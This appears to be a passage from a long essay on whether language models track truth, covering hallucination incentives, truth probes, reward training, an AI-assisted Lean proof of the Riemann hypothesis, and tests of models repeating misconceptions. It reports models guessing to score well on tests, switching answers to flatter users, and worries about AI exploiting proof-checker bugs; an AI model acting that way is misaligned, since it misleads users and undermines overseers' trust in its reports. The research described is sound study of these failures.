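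The exact bound subtracts corrections for chance. With δ at zero, the minimum for birthdays is then about 18% if the training data contain 100 million such facts, but under 8% if they contain one million. The bound also applies only to models whose output matches the frequencies in their training documents. A program that looked up birthdays in a list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent one, but it would be a poor model of the documents, because people who bring up a birthday usually give the date.

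This result supports part of the case against language models, since fitting a model to text produces falsehoods even when all the text is true. But it does not show that the models are indifferent to truth. On the same analysis, errors should be rare where the documents contain a pattern to learn, as with spelling, or repeat a fact often, as with Einstein's birthday. A person who had read the same documents would not know Kalai's birthday either, though most people would admit it.

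### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models fail to admit ignorance because of how developers grade them. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give full marks for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know", so a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, each with four options. Both can answer 60 correctly but can only guess at the other 40. One answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets ten of them right and scores 70, even though it has given 30 false answers and the first model has given none.

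The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. The cautious model still scores 60, but the guesser now scores 70 − 90 = −20. In general, an answer that has a probability *p* of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

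which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that can judge its own chances therefore does best by following the instruction.

There is some evidence that models can judge whether their own answers are right. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Before it, the model was well calibrated, meaning that options it rated 80% likely, for example, were right about 80% of the time. Afterwards it was less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues also point to experiments from 2022 in which both a model's replies about its own answers and the activity inside its network helped to predict whether those answers were right. So predicting text had taught these models something about their own reliability, and in GPT-4's case later training hid some of it. But a model that is well calibrated on exam questions, where the documents are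 mostly right, would still be confidently wrong where most documents share an error.

### When tracking the truth lowers the loss

How things behave limits what text about them is likely to contain. Suppose an almanac lists the latitude of hundreds of towns and the length of the day there on various dates. A network could memorise the entries, but it would then do badly on towns that weren't in its training data. It would have a lower loss on those towns if it had learned the geometrical relation between latitude, date and daylight.

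In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false statements alongside other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. If they are right, a network that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

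To see whether this would be enough, they trained very small networks on an artificial language. Each example names a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". In a fraction ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A network that can tell from the first pair which kind of example it is reading will predict the last word better. With a large number of possible attributes, the average saving is

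−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This comes to 0.69 when half the examples are correct, but only 0.056 when 99% are.

Even this small benefit was enough for the network to learn to distinguish true from false. With 99% of examples correct, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. For a long time after that, it predicted the correct attribute whether or not the first pair was correct. At around 7,500 batches, a pattern appeared quite suddenly in its internal activity that let a simple classifier tell the correct pairs from the random ones. At about the same time, the network began to give the correct attribute a lower probability when the first pair was wrong. The pattern never appeared in networks trained only on correct examples.

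The same experiment shows that a network can distinguish true text from false and still produce falsehoods. It lowers its loss by recognising a false text and continuing it with more falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-3-8B, a full-sized language model from Meta. They asked it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences of the same sort as after two false ones. When they shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true statements from false, the probability of the correct answer generally rose, even after false sentences.

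It is less certain that errors cluster in real text, as the argument requires. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, the researchers found that two event descriptions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false", so the figure is weak evidence about whether errors cluster.

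A limit that matters more for misconceptions is that, in the artificial language, the "true" attribute is simply the one that usually follows a subject in the training data. If most documents said that summer happens because the Earth is closer to the sun, a network trained on them could form the same internal pattern, with that claim grouped among the true ones. The experiment explains how a model could learn to distinguish what its sources generally accept from what they generally reject, which is useful only as far as the sources are right.

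### Reading truth inside larger models

Yiu and colleagues object to the word "hallucination" because it implies that a model can tell true representations from false ones, which they say it cannot. Researchers can test that claim by looking inside the network. They feed it statements already labelled true or false and record the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then fit a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights chosen so that true statements score high and false ones low. The list of weights is called a truth direction. The important test is whether the probe still works on kinds of statement it was not fitted to.

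Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of statement: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within stories, and descriptions of conduct that people generally regard as ethical or unethical. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was fitted to, and probes fitted to one kind worked well on the other four. These results show that the network can distinguish true from false in some way.

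The probes failed on flattery, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a made-up introduction in which the user claimed relevant expertise and named an answer. In some cases the model switched to the user's answer. Probes fitted to the five ordinary kinds of statement scored only about 0.55 at detecting these switches. Post-training seems to be partly responsible, because in a comparison of the model before and after it, the score of probes fitted to ordinary statements fell from 0.74 to 0.62. A probe fitted to every kind of case, including flattery, did well on all of them, so the information was present in the model in some form.

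Other results narrow the finding further. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model has to recall a fact, and fail when it must work out an intermediate result to tell whether a statement is true. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that the directions for different subjects are arranged similarly in all fourteen small models it covers. It builds on earlier work in which probes fitted to positive statements failed on negative ones. That failure suggests that a single direction does not capture everything a model represents about truth.

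Finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it. Ying and colleagues tested this by shifting the model's activations along each direction. Directions specific to one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers, but the most general direction made its answers slightly worse. The model may therefore contain a general representation of true and false that has little effect on what it writes.

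The choice of statements also leaves it unclear what the probes detect. One of the statements counted as true is that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor, which is true only in Tolkien's novel. If a probe fitted to facts about the world also classifies this statement as true, it may be detecting agreement with the relevant texts. In these experiments, the true statements are mostly also the generally accepted ones. Testing which property a probe detects would require true statements that most documents contradict.

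### Training on checked answers

Training on tasks that software can grade rewards a model for correct answers, regardless of what people usually write. If a document contains the mistake 17 × 24 = 418, pretraining makes the model more likely to repeat "418", but the later training rewards only reasoning that leads to 408. The claim that designers build models only to sound human is therefore out of date.

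Yiu and colleagues partly anticipated this. They think learning from human ratings may be another way of passing on culture, but they grant that systems that learn by acting on a world and observing the results come closer to seeking truth. The two such systems they tested on the blicket problems still did far worse than the children.

Kalai and colleagues give a small example of what the newer training can do. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten separate trials. One difficulty is that the network receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which combine most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, which the same company trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly counted one. R1 had learned a procedure that compensates for how it receives text. The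 two models also differ in other ways, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of this training.

This training has two weaknesses as a guide to truth. Software can check a sum or a computer program but not an account of what caused the First World War, so on such subjects the reward still depends on somebody's opinion. And if answers are marked only right or wrong, the training encourages guessing, as the tests do. An honest "I don't know" scores 0 like any other failure, so if some of the model's other attempts succeed, the algorithm makes that reply less likely.

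### Prediction without explanation

Deutsch could accept all these experiments and still deny that a model understands anything. In *The Fabric of Reality* he imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Given a spaceship's design, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but it couldn't explain why or how to design a better one. He adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out. We still need science because results are not explanations. On this view, the network that predicts the almanac has at best a formula for the length of the day. It need not contain the idea that the Earth's axis is tilted, just as someone can predict the outcome of a conjuring trick without knowing how it is done.

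Unlike the oracle, a language model will also write an explanation if asked. Deutsch thinks the model is reciting when it does this. The disagreement is then about whether a model's explanations have any connection with its predictions, which researchers could investigate.

Developers could test whether a network has learned an explanation by withholding the answer from its training data. For example, they could train it on ordinary geometry and astronomy, and on documents about the seasons that mention only the northern hemisphere, and then ask what the weather is like in Buenos Aires in July. Reasoning from the tilt of the Earth's axis gives the right answer, winter weather, whereas the rule of thumb that July is warm does not. Developers could also ask what would happen to the seasons if the axis stood upright. The network could not have copied correct answers from its training data, and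 they would show the reach that Deutsch regards as a mark of a good explanation.

Another test is to change a quantity inside the network. If the network uses something like a tilt to predict the length of the day, the height of the midday sun and the temperature, then changing that quantity should change all three predictions as astronomy requires. If each prediction changes separately, the network has three separate rules of thumb. The same method could show whether the explanation the network writes depends on the quantity it uses to predict.

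Such tests need careful controls. Interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and should borrow methods from the study of babies and animals. She recalls Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to slight movements of the people questioning him. He failed when he couldn't see anyone who knew the answer. A language model can also pick up cues, from the wording of a question or from a published version of the test, so researchers have to remove those cues and ask again.

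Deutsch gives little weight to good behaviour when nobody can explain what produced it. Experiments that change the inside of a network and trace the effects address part of that objection, because they begin to explain how the network produces its output. They would not meet the condition he put to Altman, because the network would still be working on a problem someone else had chosen.

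## Whether language models can discover and verify truths

Deutsch had earlier named a test that didn't depend on who chose the problem. While explaining to Naval why language models don't know what multiplication is, he said that "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong". He didn't expect them to prove it "or anything like it", though he thought they might do amazing things while trying. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's language model, had proved the conjecture.

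### The problem and the proof

Riemann's conjecture, usually called the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which have no factors except one and themselves. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but mathematicians can predict how common primes should be on average. The hypothesis is that the true count always stays close to this prediction.

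A standard formula, the area under the curve 1/log t from 2 to x, predicts about 78,627 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the formula is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, then for all but small values of x the error is less than

√x log x / 25

which allows an error of about 550 at a million. A computer can confirm this for one value of x after another, but only a proof covers all of them.

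Riemann's hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. For s greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. The hypothesis says that all the zeros, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. The further a zero lies from that line, the larger the errors in the count of primes. Mathematicians had long known that the distance is always less than 1/2. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that AI had already lowered this limit to 3/8. In the title, he mocks the phrase "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021.

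*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's account. Alpöge says he brought two quite different ideas together in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem, and then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Alpöge's example starts from a related, long-proven theorem about counting the solutions of polynomial equations. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution to be counted, just as (x − 3)² is zero twice over at x = 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times over at each of N solutions, then N ≤ D/m, so more repeats give a tighter limit on N. Primes are harder because whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The toy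 setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, using each lift in place of a repeat. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means a thousand lifts for the first million numbers. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and he says there were tens of such moments.

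### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the same claim about a family of related functions. Alpöge's reason for not publishing a paper was that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

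Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any proof of this kind. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Does the code compile without errors in Lean? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step? The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library of formal mathematics, answered all four the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

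The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not adjust it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that its main theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

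Individual mathematicians published their own checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that relies on an extra assumption added by an author. An independent checker called nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Both men used Claude to run their checks, which could raise doubts about the checks' independence, but the checking programs contain no language model, and people elsewhere got the same results.

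### What the result refutes

A language model working with a mathematician has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so Deutsch was wrong by his own test, though it is harder to say what he was wrong about. He does not seem to have responded in print.

Deutsch's failed forecast is not much of an objection by itself, because people with quite different theories made the same mistake. According to Mowshowitz, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected in July that a solution would come in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected one in about 2035. The stronger objection is to the reason Deutsch gave. He compared language models to students who get a feel for practice tests without learning any mathematics, but there were no practice tests for the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody had a correct proof for a model to imitate. Text that merely resembled a proof would not have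 helped either, since Lean rejects a proof with a gap even if the gap looks plausible. This proof is very hard to explain if models can only reproduce patterns in their documents.

This proof is less of a problem for Deutsch's theory of knowledge. He holds that a failed prediction creates a problem for a theory, and that only a better explanation refutes it. He can still say that all knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, and that this proof came from them too. But then he has to say who or what did the conjecturing. If Claude contributed any of the important ideas, he can't also maintain that language models don't conjecture.

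Deutsch might reply that he was describing GPT-4, and that developers have since started training models by rewarding them for solving problems that software can grade. That is a fair defence of what he said about the chatbots he had used, but not of step 2 of the argument, which is about language models in general. Claude is still a language model that writes one token at a time, and its developers still begin by training it to predict text.

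The proof also doesn't affect Deutsch's claim that language models are not people. Alpöge chose the problem, which Riemann had posed 167 years earlier. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who told him, within a week of the announcement, that AI is incapable of real creativity because no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that a question takes years to become that famous, while the best models have been able to do independent research in mathematics for less than a year. Deutsch had already told Altman, more than a year before the proof, that choosing the problem mattered. But when he chose the Riemann hypothesis as his test, he did not require the AI to have chosen the problem itself.

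### The mathematician's share

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge, a gifted mathematician who also knows AI, guided the work for months. As far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have found the proof on its own.

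Alpöge agrees that he guided the early stages and pointed Claude in the right direction, which few people could have done. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes him saying that as a student he secretly planned to work on the problem decades later, and tried to learn every tool he might one day recognise in it. He and Marcus disagree about what happened next. Marcus describes a brilliant mathematician driving a collaboration, whereas Alpöge describes falling behind Claude. Unlike Marcus, Alpöge was there, but he also works for the company that makes Claude, and his statement is the main evidence about who thought of what.

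Anthropic could help settle this by testing the version of Claude that Alpöge used, which had not trained on the finished proof. It could give the model the toy setting again, this time without Alpöge, and in a separate run give it only the hypothesis. If the model succeeds only from the toy setting, Alpöge supplied a step that the model could not.

Marcus's point would save Deutsch's argument only if models always needed this kind of help, and they don't. Torres summarises a report by Konstantin Kakaes in Quanta Magazine, which contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. One new theorem from one prompt is enough to refute step 2, the claim that models do not discover truths at all, even though none of these results is as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. The person who writes the prompt still chooses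 the question, but a doctoral student who proves a theorem her supervisor suggested has still made a discovery.

### A proof that nobody has read

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that a proof should give people understanding. They distinguish ordinary proofs, which mathematicians write in sentences for one another, from formal proofs, which a machine can check. Ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but they contain ideas that other mathematicians can grasp and use. A reader can also, in principle, go through an ordinary proof and see that the theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it, which nobody can do with seventeen million lines of Lean.

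This objection concerns the proof's value, not its correctness. Even an unreadable proof extends what people know. As Yates points out, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and those conclusions now hold without the "if". But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. They mostly wanted a proof to show why it is true, and so far they have learned little about that.

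In July, four months before the proof, Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", so well that you could work out the result again from the idea. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, for example, he knows without calculating that this is wrong, because the product of two odd numbers can't be even. Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof in this way. According to Torres's summary, the mathematician Terence Tao places it at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

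People have already started on a readable version. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Much of the first version was therefore unnecessary, which in Deutsch's terms made it easy to vary. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with Claude and two other AI systems. It works through the simplest case in full but reduces the general argument to thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will need years to distil the ideas, while Alpöge expects them to simplify the proof almost at once.

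Even if mathematicians come to understand the proof, Deutsch could say that they did all the understanding, just as a geologist can learn a great deal from a rock that understands nothing. But the geologist has to supply the explanation, whereas the Lean code already contains a complete argument, however hard it is to read. If Claude didn't understand why one step led to the next, we need another explanation for how the steps came to be in the right order.

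### Whether Lean did the verifying

Marcus also points out that other people and software had already done much of the work. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote Mathlib's more than two million lines of mathematics over several years, and Lean checked every step. One could conclude that Claude produced text while Lean did all the verifying, and that the second half of step 2 therefore still holds.

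This is partly true, since a model's own assurance that a long proof is correct is much weaker evidence than Lean's acceptance of it. But the same is true of people. Nobody verified the 17 million lines by reading them, and the mathematicians who declared full confidence relied on the software's report. A language model with a proof checker can establish truths, which is what matters in practice.

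It is harder to say whether the two together engage in what Popper called conjecture and criticism. Suppose a model wants to show that the product of two odd numbers is odd. It calls the numbers 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and writes that their product is 2(2ab + a) + 1. Lean rejects this step and displays the equation that it couldn't establish. The model sees that it has lost a term, tries again with

(2a + 1)(2b + 1) = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1

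and Lean accepts it. The model has made a guess, learned that it was wrong, and used the error to make a better guess. Deutsch told Naval that existing systems could do nothing of the kind.

On Popper's account, the guess and the criticism can come from different minds. Deutsch also thinks that knowledge can be created without a mind, since biological evolution creates it by producing variations blindly and keeping the ones that work. A program that wrote random lines of Lean and kept whatever passed Lean's checks would create knowledge in this limited sense, though it would almost never make progress. Claude's guesses were not blind, since they led to a proof within weeks.

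Deutsch would answer that a proof is like his campfire, which evolution can't produce because half a campfire is useless. One missing step does ruin a proof, but mathematicians divide long proofs into lemmas, smaller results that they can prove separately, and Lean can check each lemma as soon as it is finished. This gives a model many useful intermediate stages. Someone still has to think of lemmas that will fit together, and Lean doesn't help with that. According to Alpöge, Claude did some of this thinking when it proposed the length of the chain.

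Lean's criticism is also narrow. It can show that a step doesn't follow, but not that a definition is pointless, that an approach is hopeless or that a theorem isn't worth proving. Mathematicians spend much of their time on this informal kind of criticism, and a little evidence suggests that language models can help with it too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo had said that the draft was far from ready, so the problems may not have been difficult to find, but the models did not need Lean to find them.

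AI has even helped to criticise the checkers. Joachim Breitner wrote con-leche, one of the two checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and that people found a burst of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, though Breitner has never seen one try without being told to. Programmers responded by writing more checkers and proving some of them correct. A public collection now contains 36 checkers. A fallibilist should approve, because people made Lean more trustworthy by looking for its mistakes, and nobody had to treat it as infallible.

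### Working inside a formal system

Deutsch's deeper reason for doubting that a program of this kind could be creative is that it could never get outside its formal system. He gave Naval the example of Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program could list leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor disprovable from them. Deutsch thinks a program given only the standard axioms of arithmetic could never produce this theorem, because Gödel had to step outside the system and explain it.

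The example fails as a point of logic. Logicians can derive from the standard axioms that, if those axioms are consistent, they leave some statement undecided. If the axioms are consistent, though, nobody can use them to prove that they are. Deutsch's point is stronger if he means that the rules of arithmetic do not suggest Gödel's central idea of representing statements about proofs as numbers, and that someone had to think of it.

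But the same distinction counts in favour of language models. Lean's rules determine which finished proofs are acceptable, but they don't limit where the ideas come from. A model can try an analogy, borrow a method from another subject or make up a definition, all in ordinary English, before it writes any Lean. A human mathematician who publishes in Lean accepts the same restriction on the finished proof and is no less creative for it. Deutsch would need to show that the model is confined while it looks for ideas, which doesn't follow from Lean's rules.

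### New words and new meanings

Deutsch suggested to Naval that another mark of creativity is the ability to define new words or give old ones new meanings. "Evolution", "natural" and "selection" were all in use before Darwin, and "evolution" meant little more than gradual change. Darwin gave the words meanings that let people state the solution to an ancient problem in a paragraph. People, including his grandfather, had been trying to formulate the idea for a century before him.

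The sociologist Harry Collins, who wrote with Thorne about the gravitational-wave physicists, similarly argues that science needs new language. If specialists develop new concepts mainly in conversation, as those physicists did, a model trained on documents learns the new language only after people have created it. It could solve problems in the terms it was given but be unable to change those terms.

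Some mathematicians also think that finding the right language is the hardest part of their work. David Bessis is known for proving the K(π,1) conjecture for a family of symmetries. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he says that his real innovation was a set of definitions he had written for another paper, and he calls the David who proved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions. If he is right, counting the theorems AI has proved measures the less important part of mathematics.

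There is little evidence yet that language models create new concepts. Before the Riemann proof, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that his company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. Two days after the proof's release, Marcus had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in it. That was early to judge a proof of 17 million lines, and Alpöge's statement does describe new ideas, including the chain of theta lifts. Theta lifts were already familiar, but Alpöge and Claude used them in a new way.

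An earlier result is similar. In 1946 Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong. According to Physics World, OpenAI says the model applied unexpected ideas from algebraic number theory to an elementary question in geometry. OpenAI's announcement quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who concluded that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Darwin also used an existing concept where nobody had thought to use it when he took the word "selection" from breeders. But he also changed how biologists described their whole subject, and no AI result has yet done that for mathematics.

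Collins's argument is therefore more plausible as a description of what models have done so far than as a limit on what they can do. A long Lean proof contains many definitions, and a model that helps to write one has to introduce some of its own. Most of these definitions will interest no one else. But if mathematicians use some of them in other work, as others took up Bessis's definitions, the models will have added to the language of mathematics.

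### Research without a proof checker

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because software can check with certainty whether they have succeeded. Marcus doubts that the success will carry over to fields such as medicine, biology or business, which have nothing like Lean. He compares the Riemann proof to IBM's Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. The comparison understates how general language models are, since a single model can write proofs, programs and essays, while Deep Blue could only play chess. But a language model may still do its best work only where something reliable checks the results.

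Experiments cost money and their results can be ambiguous, while the proof checker Lean can definitively check every line of a proof at almost no cost. In mathematics, a model that is mediocre at picking promising ideas can therefore make up for it by trying a great many. Elsewhere it would need better judgement about what to try, and it would have to recognise for itself when an idea had failed.

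Claude's forecast about the Riemann hypothesis is a small example of how much models still depend on outside correction. Mowshowitz reports that when someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day period, it answered 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Once it had the outcome, it reviewed its reasoning and identified its biggest mistake, which was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. It could have found this mistake without the outcome, but it didn't look for one until then.

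## Whether models repeat widespread misconceptions and make them last

Lean can reject a false proof no matter how many people believe it, but no software can do the same for common beliefs about health, history or the brain. On some of these subjects, people have written down the mistake far more often than the correction. According to the argument, a model will then repeat the mistake (step 3) and entrench it (step 5). Researchers can test for repetition by asking a model questions, but to test for entrenchment they have to find out what people believe after reading the model's answers.

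### Which documents a model imitates

Suppose 100 documents take a position on some question, and 70 of them state the same misconception. Specialists wrote 20 of the 100, and other people wrote the rest.

| Authors | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 18 | 2 |
| Other people | 12 | 68 |

A model that matches the whole collection of documents states the misconception 70% of the time. If the software always picks the most likely claim, the model states the misconception every time, which makes it less accurate than the documents it learned from. A model that writes as the specialists do is wrong only 10% of the time, and is never wrong if the software always picks the claim specialists are most likely to make.

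Few questions make clear what sort of writer should answer them. Let w be the weight a model gives to the specialists' documents. The specialists are mistaken 10% of the time and the other writers 85%, so the probability of the misconception is

0.10w + 0.85(1 − w) = 0.85 − 0.75w

If w is 0.2, the specialists' share of the documents, this comes to the original 70%. Once w passes about 0.47, the misconception is the less likely claim, and a model that always picks the likeliest claim switches from always repeating the misconception to always giving the correct answer. A few words in the question could be enough to move w past that point, so the same model might repeat a misconception to one person and correct it for another.

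Imitating specialists doesn't help if they share the error. If 18 of the 20 specialists were mistaken, a model that imitated them would be wrong 90% of the time, compared with 86% for a model that matched the whole collection.

Specialists have often written most of the text on technical subjects. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, say that mainstream science dominates online material about such subjects, so models mostly reproduce it. Two physicists on the team asked GPT-5.1 about gravitational waves and the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, and marked its answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. Without retraining the model, the team then gave it ten papers on each subject from viXra, an archive of unorthodox physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative. The marks dropped to zero or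 close to it, although the answers were still fluent and detailed.

### Early tests

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, the best-known test of whether models repeat human errors. They point out that false answers can have different causes. When GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text. When it answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, it was probably repeating a misconception common in that text. They call errors of the second kind imitative falsehoods, and they expected larger models to produce more of them.

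"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" presents 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The researchers chose 437 of these by testing candidates on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropping any that it consistently got right. At its best, GPT-3 avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The test counts "No comment" as truthful, and only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative.

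Larger models generally did worse, as expected. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, so odd wording does not explain the result.

These results strongly support step 3 for models fresh from pretraining. But the researchers kept many of the questions because GPT-3 had failed them, so the 42% failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. They also thought that training models to do something other than imitate web text would help more than making them larger, and developers have since done a lot of this training.

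TruthfulQA is less informative about current models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence that test questions have leaked into training data. Some answers can also be identified as true or false by their style. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a simple classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using only six surface features of each answer and not the question. One likely reason is that the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

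*Reliability Check* (Khatun and Brown, 2023) tested a GPT-3.5 model on 1,268 statements of six kinds, each worded four ways. Where the truth about a misconception was known, 26% of the replies were wrong, compared with under 5% for conspiracy theories. In all four wordings, the model agreed that astronauts seem weightless because they are too far from Earth for its gravity to matter. In fact, gravity is nearly as strong in low orbit as on the ground, and astronauts float because they and their spacecraft are falling together.

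Wording made some difference to how many of 98 misconceptions the model got wrong. It made 29 errors when the researchers asked "Is this true?" and 24 when they addressed it as "a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge". Khatun says in the University of Waterloo's *Cheriton researchers find that large language models validate misinformation* (2023) that putting "I think" before a statement made the model more likely to agree, even if the statement was false. But on misconceptions, that wording produced the fewest errors, 21.

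### Later models and common myths

Newer assistants do better when asked directly whether a myth is true. In *Who believes more myths about humans*, an early ChatGPT correctly judged 85% of 48 statements about psychology, compared with 50% for final-year psychology students. It rejected the claim that subliminal messages sell products, which 83% of the students believed, so it was not simply repeating the majority view. But it accepted the claim that students learn best when teaching matches their "learning style", such as visual or auditory, which research has repeatedly failed to support and 95% of the students also got wrong. On a list of 23 statements about the brain and learning, ChatGPT made three mistakes, all among the four items that education professionals most often got wrong. This fits the 100-document example, in which a model that imitates well-informed writers keeps the errors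 those writers share.

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models about 50 such myths. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. People in an earlier study accepted 51% to 63%. All 50 statements count as false, so the models' low rates may partly reflect a general tendency to reject statements.

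In the same experiment, the models' answers depended heavily on context. When Koopman and Zuccon supplied a model-written passage defending each myth, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths and Gemini 51%, though Llama 4 accepted only 4%. When the passage argued against the myth, three of the four models accepted none. The models had evidently learned both the myths and the arguments against them.

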